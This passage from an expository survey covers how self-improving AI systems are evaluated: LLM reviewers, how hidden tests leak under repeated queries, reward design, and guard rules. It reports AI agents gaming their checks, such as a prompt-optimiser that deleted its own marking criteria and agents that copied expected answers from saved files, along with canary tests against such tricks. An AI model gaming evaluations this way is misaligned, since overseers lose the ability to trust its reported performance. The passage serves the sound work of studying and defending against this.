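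That something may be better science or a more convincing style. No person read the papers, and the writers and four reviewers were all GPT-5.5 with different instructions. The reviewers are likely to share more errors than the members of Zhou's panel, who came from different developers and still approved many of the same wrong answers. Zhou's remedy of making the judge commit to its own answer first can't be used on papers.

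The average also depends on which reviewers are on the panel. Of the best writer's 100 papers, Sakana's reviewer accepted 5 and the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 86. That second reviewer had been the most accurate of the four on human papers, agreeing with 88% of the known decisions and accepting 45 out of 100. Only human readers could determine whether the machine-written papers deserved acceptance nearly twice as often as the human ones or the reviewer was less accurate on them.

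Iacob and colleagues treated the high acceptance rate as a bias. After each replacement, they collected the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29–31% of the Red Queen writers' papers, and they describe it as equally strict with both. But that follows only if the papers are equally good. If the machine-written ones are worse, the reviewer is still too lenient with them. It also agreed with the known decisions less often, 80% of the time.

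In mathematics, the system had to write proofs for 20 Olympiad problems. Three model graders gave its best prover an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built prover. Without the system's own grader, its prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08. The hand-built prover also earned full marks more often, 55.0% of the time against 48.3%.

The system's own grader gave full marks to 12 of the 20 proofs by the system's prover, while the other two graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three gave full marks to 11 of the hand-built prover's proofs. The system's grader had agreed best with human grades on other proofs, so its extra full marks may have been correct. The prover may also have learned to satisfy this particular grader.

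### How a hidden test wears out

The Red Queen system checks its reviewers against the same anchor at every checkpoint. Each decision based on a hidden test reveals a little about the test, even if nobody sees the questions.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an agent knows none of the answers. It submits random guesses and learns its score. If the score is below half, it reverses all its guesses. After doing this 101 times, it takes the majority answer to each question. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, its expected score on the hidden test is about

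$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 60% after 101 submissions and 79% after 1,001. On new questions, the agent would still get 50%.

A one-word reply, like the one in Guo and colleagues' sealed audit, leaks more slowly. Each reply is either "accepted" or "rejected", so if the agent makes no random choices, its first ten candidates must come from at most 1,023 possibilities. If the hidden cases are independent and scores lie between 0 and 1, then with 95% probability the hidden score of every one of $M$ possible candidates is within

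$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. With 1,000 cases, $\Delta$ is 4.3 percentage points for a single candidate, 7.3 points after ten rounds and 19 points after a hundred. These are worst-case limits, and an agent that isn't trying to exploit the replies would probably do much less damage.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, found a way to slow the leak in machine-learning competitions. The Ladder announces a new best score only if a submission beats the last announced one by at least a fixed step, $\eta$, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the step is 0.01, it can announce at most about a hundred improvements, so most replies reveal very little. However the competitors adapt, the announced best score is, with high probability, within an error of order

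$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true best score, provided the designer picks a suitable step. Since $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, a thousand extra submissions do little harm. But halving the error takes roughly eight times as many test cases, compared with four for a test that is used once. The guarantee also covers only the best score so far. This suits a loop that needs to know whether a candidate beats the incumbent, but tells it little about why a candidate failed.

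*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that gives more detailed answers. An analyst can see one dataset but not a second, the holdout, which comes from the same source. For each question, a program compares the results on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the visible set's result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.

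If the threshold for the gap between visible and hidden scores is 4 points, a candidate that scores 85% on the visible cases and 83% on the hidden ones gets the reply "85%". If its hidden score is 60%, the reply is a number near 60% and uses one unit of the budget. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget. Once the budget runs out, the guarantee ends and the analyst needs new data.

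The method would work badly with tests that the agent writes itself. It relies on the visible and hidden cases coming from the same source, so that their results normally agree. In the Breakout loop, self-scores were high while play was poor, so almost every question would use up part of the budget.

### When rewards add up to real progress

Both methods control what the system learns from a hidden test. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, look instead at how to turn the test's results into a reward. They start from an old idea for making agents curious, which is to reward an agent when its model of the world becomes better at predicting or compressing what it experiences. Let $L(m)$ be a model's prediction error on a fixed hidden set, the audit, and let the reward at step $t$ be the fall in that error:

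$$r_t=L(m_{t-1})-L(m_t)$$

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate term cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=L(m_0)-L(m_T)$$

If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.40, rises to 0.45 and then falls to 0.35, the rewards are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.10. They add up to 0.15, the total improvement, so the agent can't collect more by getting worse and then better again.

The minus sign is essential because an agent rewarded only for falls in error could alternate between 0.45 and 0.35 forever, earning 0.10 with each fall. Mittal and Gupta found that the signed version resisted both this trick, which they call clip-farming, and the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for novelty can keep watching random static. Under the signed version, static earns nothing because it doesn't help the agent predict the audit.

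An audit has a limited number of cases, so the error it measures can differ from the error on the population those cases represent. If $\Delta_n$ is the largest such difference for any model the agent could produce, the total measured reward is at most the true improvement plus $2\Delta_n$. The factor of two covers a difference at the start and another at the end. With the 1,000 cases and ten rounds above, $2\Delta_n$ is about 0.15, so a total reward of 0.20 would guarantee a true improvement of at least about 0.05.

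Mittal and Gupta emphasise that this allowance doesn't grow with time. An agent can adapt for a million steps without weakening the bound, as long as the audit is large enough to control every model in a class chosen beforehand. A large neural network could break this condition, because it might memorise the whole audit if the answers leak. $\Delta_n$ would then be so large that the bound is uninformative.

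The audit must also stay fixed, or the terms no longer cancel. If the error falls by 0.10 because someone swapped in easier cases, the agent is rewarded for an improvement that never happened. The audit must also stay sealed, because in experiments an attacker that received exact scores from a reused audit could exploit it. Using a fresh subsample each time, rounding the scores, applying the Ladder or releasing the result only once kept the attack below $2\Delta_n$.

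Even when every condition holds, the theorem's "true improvement" means improvement on the kind of cases the audit contains. The theorem also doesn't guarantee progress, since an agent that never improves satisfies it with a total reward of zero.

### A proof checker with a changing benchmark

The theorem requires a fixed set of cases, but with a fixed checker, the cases can change. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) cites a system of self-modifying proof agents whose benchmark changes along with them, while Lean remains the trusted checker of each proof.

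Lean doesn't measure how hard or interesting a theorem is, though. If the benchmark drifted towards easy theorems, the share of problems solved would rise, as it would with lenient marking, even though every proof would still be valid. A designer could limit this effect by giving the incumbent and the candidate the same new problems, and by keeping some old ones so that results from different months remain comparable.

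### Rules that outrank the judge

A proof checker can't verify most work, but simple rules can still block some bad changes. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes PROCTOR, a system that rewrites the instructions of agents that review contracts. One model proposes an edit, and a program checks that it isn't too large, doesn't tell the agent to open files or run commands, and leaves the output in the required format. A second model, the Teacher, then judges the edit, but it can't approve one that fails the program's checks. If the edit passes both steps, the system applies it and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall.

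Wahi adopted these rules after an early prototype improved its score by deleting its own marking criteria. The prototype was meant to make a model's ratings of code agree with reference ratings. One edit replaced the criteria with a placeholder, and the model then returned text that the scoring program couldn't read. The program silently recorded every rating as 3 out of 5. Because the reference ratings were often near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the edit was selected.

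Wahi counts 13 changes that the rules stopped or reversed over about fifty rounds. Six of these had lowered the pass rate, and three told an agent to read files or run commands. The count somewhat overstates what the rules caught, because it includes the placeholder edit, which by Wahi's account only a human audit had caught.

PROCTOR also uses *canaries*, test cases that no honest agent can pass. The first was created by accident, when one case in a set of 47 wrongly required agents to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract. Some agents passed all 47, which revealed that they had found the expected answers in saved files. When Wahi removed their access to files, the score was 68.1%. A canary works only while the agent doesn't recognise it, because an agent that did could deliberately fail it and copy the answers to all the other cases.

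The proposing model does not control these rules or the stored answers, but they can be wrong. In one case, a data-import error caused a contract without required tax clauses to be labelled compliant. The optimiser then removed correct tax rules from the agent's instructions so that the agent would agree with the label. A rule that compares pass rates would approve that edit. Wahi also has no mechanical fix for a judge that rates a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year term.

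### Let the criteria guide, but not decide

In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) let the marking criteria in their system, RuHarness, change freely, but don't use them to decide which version to keep. RuHarness improves the software around a language-model agent, such as its instructions, tools and memory. In each round, it turns recurring failures into new criteria, and a judge checks these against records of the agent's behaviour without seeing whether the agent succeeded. RuHarness then ranks the criteria, partly by how well they separate successful attempts from failures, and uses the top ten to guide up to three proposed changes. A criterion becomes dormant when the failure it describes stops appearing, and can return if the failure does.

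Scores on a separate set of validation tasks determine whether a change is accepted. A useless criterion written by the system wastes an attempt but can't raise the validation score. With a Qwen model, the final agents averaged 53.7% on unseen tasks from five fields, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method. With a GLM model, the averages were 38.0% and 32.7%.

Reusing the validation tasks in every round can still make them less informative, and they can also become too easy. RuHarness accepts a change only if it raises the validation score by more than 5 percentage points. Once the agent scores 95%, no change can qualify, even if the criteria describe its remaining weaknesses well.

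### Admitting an evaluator only after a comparison

Li and colleagues have a model write the evaluator, then compare the evaluator's verdicts with those of a trusted program. The tasks in their main experiment involve changing files on a computer, so the final state of the files shows whether a task succeeded. The model uses a task's instructions to create examples of correct, incorrect and nearly correct results, and writes a program to tell them apart. That evaluator then stays fixed while the system searches for better ways to do the task.

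Experts had already written a verifier for each task, and the models never saw these verifiers. Li and colleagues used an evaluator only if it agreed with the expert verifier on at least 85% of the examples. For the 30 file tasks, the two agreed on all 141 examples that the model had created, but on only 113 of 122 different results that agents later produced. The perfect score therefore overstated their agreement, probably because the same model family had written both the examples and the evaluators.

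Even with these errors, the evaluators were useful. GLM-5.2, the weaker of two models, completed 6 of the 30 tasks by the expert verifier's standard before the search and 18 after it. Claude went from 27 to 30. Li and colleagues didn't compare the search with an equal number of unguided tries, so some of this gain may come from having more attempts.

The evaluators also accepted three of GLM-5.2's final results that the expert verifier rejected. In one case, the agent had to put a placeholder file in each of eight empty folders, but the evaluator checked only five of them. The system compared this result with a correct one from Claude, found the three unchecked folders and added them to the evaluator. It repaired the other two evaluators in the same way, and none of the three accepted its faulty result again.

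The system never controlled the expert verifier's verdicts, but neither program can evaluate results it can't observe. Li and colleagues had to leave out three database tasks because the evaluator couldn't observe enough of the result to determine whether the agent had succeeded.

The repairs also depended on the expert verifier to reveal which evaluators were wrong. Li and colleagues considered replacing it with a simple rule that flags any accepted result from the weaker model that differs from the stronger model's. When they applied the rule to the finished runs, it caught all three faulty results but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct ones.
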